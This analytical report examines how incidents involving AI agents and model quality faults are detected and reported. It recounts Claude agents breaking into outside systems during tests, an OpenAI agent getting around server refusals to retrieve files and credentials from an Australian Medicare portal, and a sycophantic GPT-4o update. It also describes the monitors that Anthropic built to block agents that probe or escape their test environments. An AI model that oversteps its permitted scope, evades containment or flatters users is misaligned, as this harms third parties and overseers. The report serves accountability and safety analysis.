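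These delays are long even by the standards of ordinary break-ins. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that, in the security firm Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations took a median of about nine days to find an intrusion themselves and 25 days to hear of one from outsiders. Some of those intruders imitated administrators and removed evidence, whereas Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it did in the four break-ins. The comparison is loose, because Mandiant measures how long victims took to notice and Anthropic was the operator of the intruding agent. But it suggests that Anthropic's cases went unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking.

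### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic largely admits this in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments.

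Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample, but if it was 5% of runs, the chance of including at least one of the six runs disclosed in July would be about 26%. The review would then still have to detect what was wrong.

The main change is a classifier that checks in real time whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The model can now be contained before anyone understands the alert, and the only loss from a false alarm is a test run. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and installed a similar classifier in them.

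Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look outside the environment for a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope.

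The monitor matters most when the test environment cannot be sealed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access. A check for unexpected connections would have helped little, because the monitor had to distinguish permitted uses of the internet from forbidden ones.

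Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the break-ins. This is encouraging, but the company built the monitors after learning about those incidents. Anthropic seems somewhat cautious too. According to AFP, it has since turned off Claude's internet access during all internal testing until it confirms that its measures also catch the behaviour in the October report.

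Better monitors will not help if people dismiss their flags. In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake, with better evidence, when they let the June run continue.

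### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Anthropic is only one company, and a careful one may find more failures simply because it searches more. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has tried to collect cases across the industry in its Agent Incident Ledger (October 2026). The ledger includes publicly reported incidents in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. It has 59 entries from July 2025 to September 2026, and the count was still 59 on 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

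| How the failure came to light | Incidents | Share (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later review | 18 | 31% |
| Visible damage | 16 | 27% |
| Security control | 11 | 19% |
| Outside report | 8 | 14% |
| Not stated | 6 | 10% |

Security controls caught fewer than one in five of the 59 incidents. In 24 cases, about two in five, the operator learned of the failure through visible damage or an outside report, after it had already hurt or alarmed someone. The largest group was found in later review, which fits Anthropic's experience.

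The table's categories are less clear-cut than they look. Anthropic's July post mostly describes a retrospective review, but one sentence attributes the discovery to "additional evaluation monitoring", so a cataloguer could reasonably put the incidents under either later review or a security control. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify, because the victim's own security system caught it, while OpenAI found out through an alert about something else. Manifold also has a commercial interest in showing that existing controls miss a lot. That doesn't make its count wrong, but the count would be more convincing if a second person independently classified the same 59 cases.

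The ledger's median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure is 70 days, and its median time from discovery to disclosure is 20 days. The median time from first action to discovery is not necessarily the 50-day difference. For example, if three incidents took 68, 0 and 10 days to discover and then 2, 20 and 90 days to disclose, the median total would be 70 days and the median from discovery to disclosure would be 20, as in the ledger, but the median time to discovery would be 10 days.

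Dates are known for only 43 of the 59 incidents, and the missing 16 could move the median delay a long way. The median of the known delays is the 22nd shortest. The median of all 59 could be anywhere from the 14th shortest known delay, if the missing delays were all shorter than the known ones, to the 30th, if they were all longer. Companies may also be more willing to publish flattering dates, though this can't be determined from these figures.

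Many of the incidents are also not independent. A company that searches its archive can disclose several cases on the same day. If eight of the 43 dated incidents came from one such announcement and all had delays above the median, removing them would move the median from the 22nd-shortest delay to the 18th. One disclosure can also lead to another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks* soon reported that Meta's models had also hacked outside parties during testing. Incidents may therefore cluster in the ledger more because companies were searching for them than because failures had become more frequent.

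The date of public disclosure is also a rough measure of how long the people affected had to wait to be told. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that customer safety should come first, and that this may mean contacting users before going public. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police two days before it published its report, but one of the organisations in the July incidents had still heard nothing when the break-in was made public.

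The ledger is of limited use for preventing future incidents because companies disclose so little. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause, and the agent's exact model and version were identified in only 12% (about seven). Companies need such details to know what to search for in their own look-back reviews.

### The failures that are missing

A bigger problem is that the ledger can contain only failures that someone detected and disclosed. Average detection times therefore leave out failures that nobody has noticed, whose detection times are already long and still growing.

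Suppose ten failures begin on the same day. Their operators find four after 10 days, two after 60 and two after 200, and never find the other two. The detection delays in a list of known failures would then depend on when somebody compiled it.

| Failures counted | Number | Median days to detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those found within 100 days | 6 | 10 |
| Those found within a year | 8 | 35 |
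| All ten | 10 | 60 |

The early list makes detection look six times faster than it was. The median for all ten is 60 days, however long the last two stay hidden, because half the failures were found within that time. A mean for all ten cannot be calculated, because the last two have no detection times yet.

In practice, failures begin at different times, and the recent ones are especially misleading because the ledger includes only those found quickly. On 30 October, an incident that began on 1 September could show a delay of at most 59 days, below the ledger's median of 70. Any September failure that will take longer to surface is missing. If companies are also using more agents each month, a growing share of all failures is recent, and the ledger is weighted towards those found quickly. A later edition could report a longer median even if detection had improved.

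Disclosure can distort the figures in the other direction, because a company has little reason to publish anything when a control blocks an agent within seconds and nobody outside is affected. Including such cases would lower the median and increase the share caught by security controls, so 11 out of 59 is weak evidence of how often controls work. The ledger may give too bleak a picture of the failures that companies catch and too favorable a picture of failures as a whole, and it doesn't show which effect is larger.

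One poll suggests that the ledger misses many incidents. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that 88% of UK firms polled said they had had an agent-related security incident in the past year, and only 36% of those polled said they could contain one within 24 hours. If the poll covered only 100 firms, that would mean at least 88 incidents in one country, more than the ledger has for the whole world over 15 months. The business-software company ServiceNow commissioned the poll and, like Manifold, benefits from concern about agents. Respondents may also have counted minor events that would not meet Manifold's rule about harmful actions.

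Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. In February, the security vendor PointGuard AI (2026) announced a list of nearly 80 significant AI-related security incidents since the start of 2025. The list also includes demonstrated vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, which need not involve an agent doing anything wrong. The announcement dates more than half of the incidents to "the first 90 days of 2026", but it was published on the 49th day of the year.

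A company can estimate how quickly its own agents' failures are noticed more accurately by deliberately planting failures than by using any public list. If it plants 20 and its staff find 12 within a week, it can report that they found 60% in that time, because it also knows about the eight they missed. The result applies only to the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

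## The Medicare portal case and the deadlines for telling outsiders

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September. Services Australia had not noticed the access itself, so it could not respond until then. Several laws and codes now set deadlines for such warnings, but hardly any would have applied to this case.

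### What the agent did

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. As part of its training, the model had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics.

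When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it ran commands on the server without a password, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached any patient's records. Australian officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

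The government's server refused several of the agent's requests. "The AI agent found a way around those blocks," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Each refusal could have alerted both the government and OpenAI, whose agent repeatedly asked for things it could not have. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

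### Where the 83 days went

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the following sequence. All times are in eastern Australian time, which puts the access early on 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
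| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

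(Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but the first date is in UTC and the second is Australian.)

OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the Medicare incident and at least 29 more to report it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in led the company to search the records of what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

The 29 days are harder to defend. The search had found activity at four Australian government bodies, and OpenAI would have needed some time to work out what its models had done at each. But Anthropic, in a similar position in July, began contacting the affected organisations within three days. OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief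 executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the formal notice. It does not report whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

"We also should have handled our response better," OpenAI conceded on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament at a hearing on 6 October, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

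The public learned of the case 43 days after OpenAI discovered it, compared with a median of 20 days in Manifold's ledger. The last 14 of those days came after OpenAI sent its email, so the Australian government shares responsibility for them.

### An email to the tip-off address

OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day but did not find the email until 2:12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday.

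The wording may have slowed them down as well. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief told colleagues on Monday about "a potential vulnerability". Security teams receive many reports of flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and they can reasonably handle those in an ordinary daily queue. OpenAI did say in the email that its model had read internal program files and created a test file on the server, so an attentive reader could have seen that this was already a break-in. A subject line such as "our AI model accessed your server in June" would have made that hard to miss.

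The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Organisations normally replace credentials as soon as they learn of a leak, but for 18 days OpenAI's written account gave Services Australia no reason to do so.

Ministers had a similar problem with the other three bodies. On 24 September Marles said the agents' contact with them appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. It said it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible.

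Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet these requirements. A deadline addresses only timeliness. OpenAI could have met almost any deadline by sending the same five paragraphs to the same inbox on 13 August.

(There was also a small dispute over who wrote them. OpenAI's security and legal teams used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and people reviewed and sent the result, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili*. Kwon had told the hearing that he did not believe AI was involved but would check.)

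### The deadlines

Four sets of official rules and one voluntary company framework are relevant here.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What starts the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Becoming aware of the incident |
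| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Discovering the incident |
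| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Learning of, or determining, the incident |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or no fixed time | Not specified in press accounts |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and safety components in regulated products. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with 15 days as the outer limit. It may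 send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

**The EU code of practice** is voluntary, but it fills in the details of a binding duty. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. The code gives them 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that Article 73 lacks. As under Article 73, they have 2 days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harms.

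California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines incidents more narrowly. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

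New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition but sets a much shorter reporting limit of 72 hours. In the bill the legislature first passed, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul said that under the final agreement they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This change could delay reports by weeks, since a developer may have grounds to suspect an incident long before it makes that determination.

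OpenAI's framework came out of a dispute about incidents that none of these definitions clearly covers. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had reported them.

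OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide what happens next. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which may include notifying third parties, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. So there is no deadline for telling the people who most urgently need to know. OpenAI may have good reason not to publish a complicated case quickly, but it could set a separate, much shorter limit for privately warning the affected organisation.

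The first six reports also show that OpenAI was far from meeting its own targets, as the oldest described an event from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

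### The Medicare dates under each clock

Suppose every rule had been in force and covered the case, and that OpenAI became aware on 12 August, the latest possible date.

| Clock | Deadline | How much later OpenAI's email came | Would the rule really have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | No: not yet in force, and the harm was too small |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days | Doubtful: an internal model, and a breach that may not be serious enough |
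| OpenAI's framework, 6 business days | 20 August | 21 days | No: OpenAI had not yet adopted it |
| Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | No: not a high-risk system, no serious harm and not in the EU |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | No: no death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's framework, 12 business days | 28 August | 13 days | No: OpenAI had not yet adopted it, and the slow track seems more likely |

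OpenAI would have missed every one of these deadlines by about two weeks or more, though only the EU code would have bound it. Australia had no rule of its own. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that notification was currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

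The rules also send reports to the wrong recipients for a case like this. Even if OpenAI had met the New York deadline, it would have told an office in New York. None of the four official reporting duties requires the developer to contact the organisation its model broke into. An authority could pass the warning on, but that would add another delay, and Services Australia's experience shows how long a message can wait in one inbox. Governments want these reports mainly to see patterns across the industry and to prepare for large emergencies. That is sensible, but a victim needs a direct message with enough detail to fix the vulnerability.

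### Models used only inside a company

The EU code is the closest fit, because OpenAI has signed it and an agent that hacks a government server might well count as a cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites the code to dispute OpenAI's claim that neither the company nor the AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. But the Medicare agent ran on an internal model, and it isn't clear that EU rules cover such models.

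The AI Act mostly regulates models and systems that a company places on the EU market or puts into service there. It excludes research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals (explanatory notes at the start of the law) suggests that purely internal use is also excluded, unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. On this reading, an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release is outside the Act, whatever it does on the internet.

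There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that the exclusion for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that browses live government websites is in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a research model in training may not have one. The second, stronger argument is that signatories to the code undertake to manage risks over a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. If the model behind an incident later becomes a product, or is an early version of one, the incident arguably belongs to that product's history. This argument would cover many incidents during training, but probably not one involving a model that never leads to a product.

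California's approach is clearer. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model, whether or not they release it. Its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. This seems the better starting point, because the Hugging Face agents, the Medicare agent and Anthropic's July cases all came from training or testing. However, California's threshold of harm excludes the Medicare case.

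### When the clock should start

All four official deadlines run from when the developer knows something, so in the Medicare case they would not have covered the first 54 days. Meeting a 15-day limit would have moved the notification from day 83 to day 69, and meeting a 72-hour limit would have moved it to day 57. Cutting the limit from 15 days to three would therefore have saved only 12 days, while earlier detection could have saved up to 54.

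A deadline of this kind may reward a company for not looking for incidents. For example, two developers' agents might each cause the same ten reportable incidents. One developer keeps full transcripts, searches them and finds all ten. It then has to file ten reports and faces a penalty if any is late (up to $1 million per violation for a large developer in California). The other deletes its transcripts after a month and finds nothing. Neither has broken the reporting deadline, but the second developer looks safer because it has reported no incidents.

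The deadline also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One of OpenAI's teams saw the agents' message board 40 days before the leaders running the July response learned of it. If a company becomes aware only when its leaders or lawyers do, poor escalation postpones the deadline. But if one engineer's observation is enough, the time limit may start running from an event that the engineer reasonably took for a bug. New York's original wording about reasonable belief is a decent compromise, because it depends on what the facts supported rather than on who had reached a formal conclusion.

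Counting the deadline from the incident itself would be worse, though. With a 15-day limit from the access, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 July and already 39 days late when the company found the case. Honest reporting should not depend on a developer choosing to admit a violation when it could keep quiet about something that nobody else has noticed.

The usual reply to the objection, that other duties require companies to look, is partly true. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and the words "keep track of" in Article 55 imply some effort to find incidents. The code suggests methods such as following media reports and incident databases and making it easy for users to report problems. These methods would have done little in the Medicare case, because the only records of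 the access were in OpenAI's own logs and on a server whose owner had not noticed anything.

In California, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They can be fined for failing to follow it. The requirement at least covers the right activities, but each company writes its own framework and could make its commitments vague enough to meet easily.

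OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their archives although no deadline required it, so the incentive not to look can be overcome. But they began after the Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the industry, and a company that has had no such shock may feel less need to search.

Australia is now considering both kinds of duty together. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings the government did not release. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in September, required officials to examine reporting "obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems", so the review covered much more than the deadline. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI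 Medicare Breach* (2026). Such reporting would cover cases well below California's threshold. The government will also consider requiring developers to maintain safety controls throughout development and to detect serious risks, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*.

Much of this is still only a plan. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date. HeadTopics reports that the length of the reporting period is undecided, but that companies that report within it should get some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to stay quiet.

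The length of the notification deadline may matter less than the duty to detect. If Australia had required developers to screen every run with internet access within seven days, and then allowed them 15 days to notify, Services Australia would have heard by day 22, provided that the screening worked. With a 72-hour deadline and no duty to screen, it would have heard on day 57, and only because of what had happened at Hugging Face.

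## Quality faults that ordinary measurements missed

A fault that merely makes an AI product worse is a silent failure. Each bad answer resembles the mistakes a properly working model also makes, so the fault leaves no traces as clear as those of an agent breaking into a server, which a search of stored records can find. Companies often depend on users to notice such faults.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. False alarms were also more common for AI, at 11.0% against 3.8%. The gap may have narrowed since, because nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview. But users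 often had to report bad model output, and Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from ones built for other kinds of service.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began complaining, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

| Fault | Began | Known reach | Fixed |
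| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

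The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. Some users were affected more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The rest saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted each other.

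The corruption fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The token fault was harder to pin down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and picking among the more likely ones. Claude's servers used a fast approximate method to find the more likely tokens, and under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround for an earlier bug had been hiding this fault since December 2024. In August, engineers fixed the earlier bug and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault.

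Anthropic used benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks, and a staged rollout in which a small "canary" group received each change first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic does not separately explain why the canary groups showed nothing, but it is probably because a small group reveals only large effects, and the routing error at first affected one request in 125. A load-balancing change then made the error more common, and staff had little reason to treat that as a change to the model.

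User complaints led Anthropic to all three faults, but slowly. The first reports came in early August, but the company could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The routing error therefore lasted 30 days before the first fix, although users had begun reporting problems within days.

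Users also waited for confirmation. On 9 September, 35 days after the routing error began, Willison's blog post *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted a notice that listed the error as resolved. According to the postmortem, the fix may not have reached all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. Anthropic was also still finding affected models, and on 12 September it added Opus 3 to the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

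Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and promised tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one, although this was slightly less efficient.

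### Why small declines disappear in an average

Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of its tasks and an update lowers that to 88%. An engineer who tests both versions wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop (the power of the test) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

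Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. To detect a difference between 90% and 88%, the engineer needs about 3,800 runs of each version.

Suppose a fault lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, but only on 0.8% of requests, the share that Claude's routing error affected at first. (The 10-point figure is hypothetical, since Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were.) The average then falls by 0.08 points. That is 1/25 of the two-point drop, and because the formula squares the difference, the engineer needs about 2.2 million runs of each version.

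| What the engineer compares | Success rates | Runs on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two versions, one slightly worse on all requests | 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
| All traffic, with the fault on 16% of requests | 90% and 88.4% | 5,900 |
| All traffic, with the fault on 0.8% of requests | 90% and 89.92% | 2.2 million |
| Healthy servers and affected servers | 90% and 80% | 200 |

If a run costs $2, the 2.2-million-run comparison costs nearly $9 million and the comparison between servers costs $800. The fault is the same, but the first comparison costs far more because it mixes the affected requests with 124 times as many healthy ones.

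The engineer doesn't know beforehand which servers are at fault, so they have to split the results in every way that might matter. Claude's faults show why they should split them by route and version as well as by server. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a tester who reached Claude through Google would have found almost nothing. Anthropic reports that the corruption fault affected Opus 4.1 and the token fault affected Haiku 3.5, but it doesn't report either fault in the other model.

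Splitting also produces more false alarms. If a company has 60 combinations of server type, route and version and tests each at the 5% level, about three will seem to have changed by chance. Dividing the 5% by 60 brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but each combination then needs about 440 runs rather than 200. A full round takes about 26,000 runs, plus those for comparison, which is still far below 2.2 million.

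Another way to save runs is to give both versions the same questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that ignores every question on which two versions score the same. If the versions are equally good, each should do better on about half of the remaining questions. In the example of 90% and 88%, if the old version alone succeeds on 3% of the questions and the new version alone on 1%, the engineer needs roughly 800 questions instead of 3,800.

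Kübler and colleagues also measured how much scores change for harmless reasons. When they reran an open model, or moved it to different hardware or software, its score changed on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions, and their test correctly detected no decline. They detected a 0.3-point drop over about 20,000 questions in a larger model after making some of its calculations less precise. That drop may be due to chance, since one that large would occur about once in 40 comparisons of equally good models, and the researchers made 17. The method also helps less with agents, whose runs tend to vary more. If an agent's success on a task were pure luck each time, pairing results by task would not reduce the number of runs needed.

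### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's tests measured the wrong thing, so running them more times would not have helped.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had generally looked good. So had an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that might have supported their impression, and the company decided to launch because users had responded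 well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said this team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though both could be true if the discussion was not included in the formal test results.

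The A/B test was probably accurate about what users liked. But the update included training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make it more agreeable. The company then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, so a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, soon after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Complaints led to action much faster here than they did for Claude a few months later, probably because everyone had the same faulty version and could easily post examples, such as a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

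Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. That March, OpenAI's leaders had received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These were not complaints, and complaint channels are a poor way to find a fault that users enjoy. The harm could still be serious, as the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although it does not tie each case to a particular version.

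### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, seven months after its account of the server faults, Anthropic published a similar account of problems with its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes the problems to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
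| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write more briefly | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic changed the default deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which mattered more to users. The bug affected sessions that a user returned to after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once at that point, but it kept clearing it at every turn. The agent continued working as it gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

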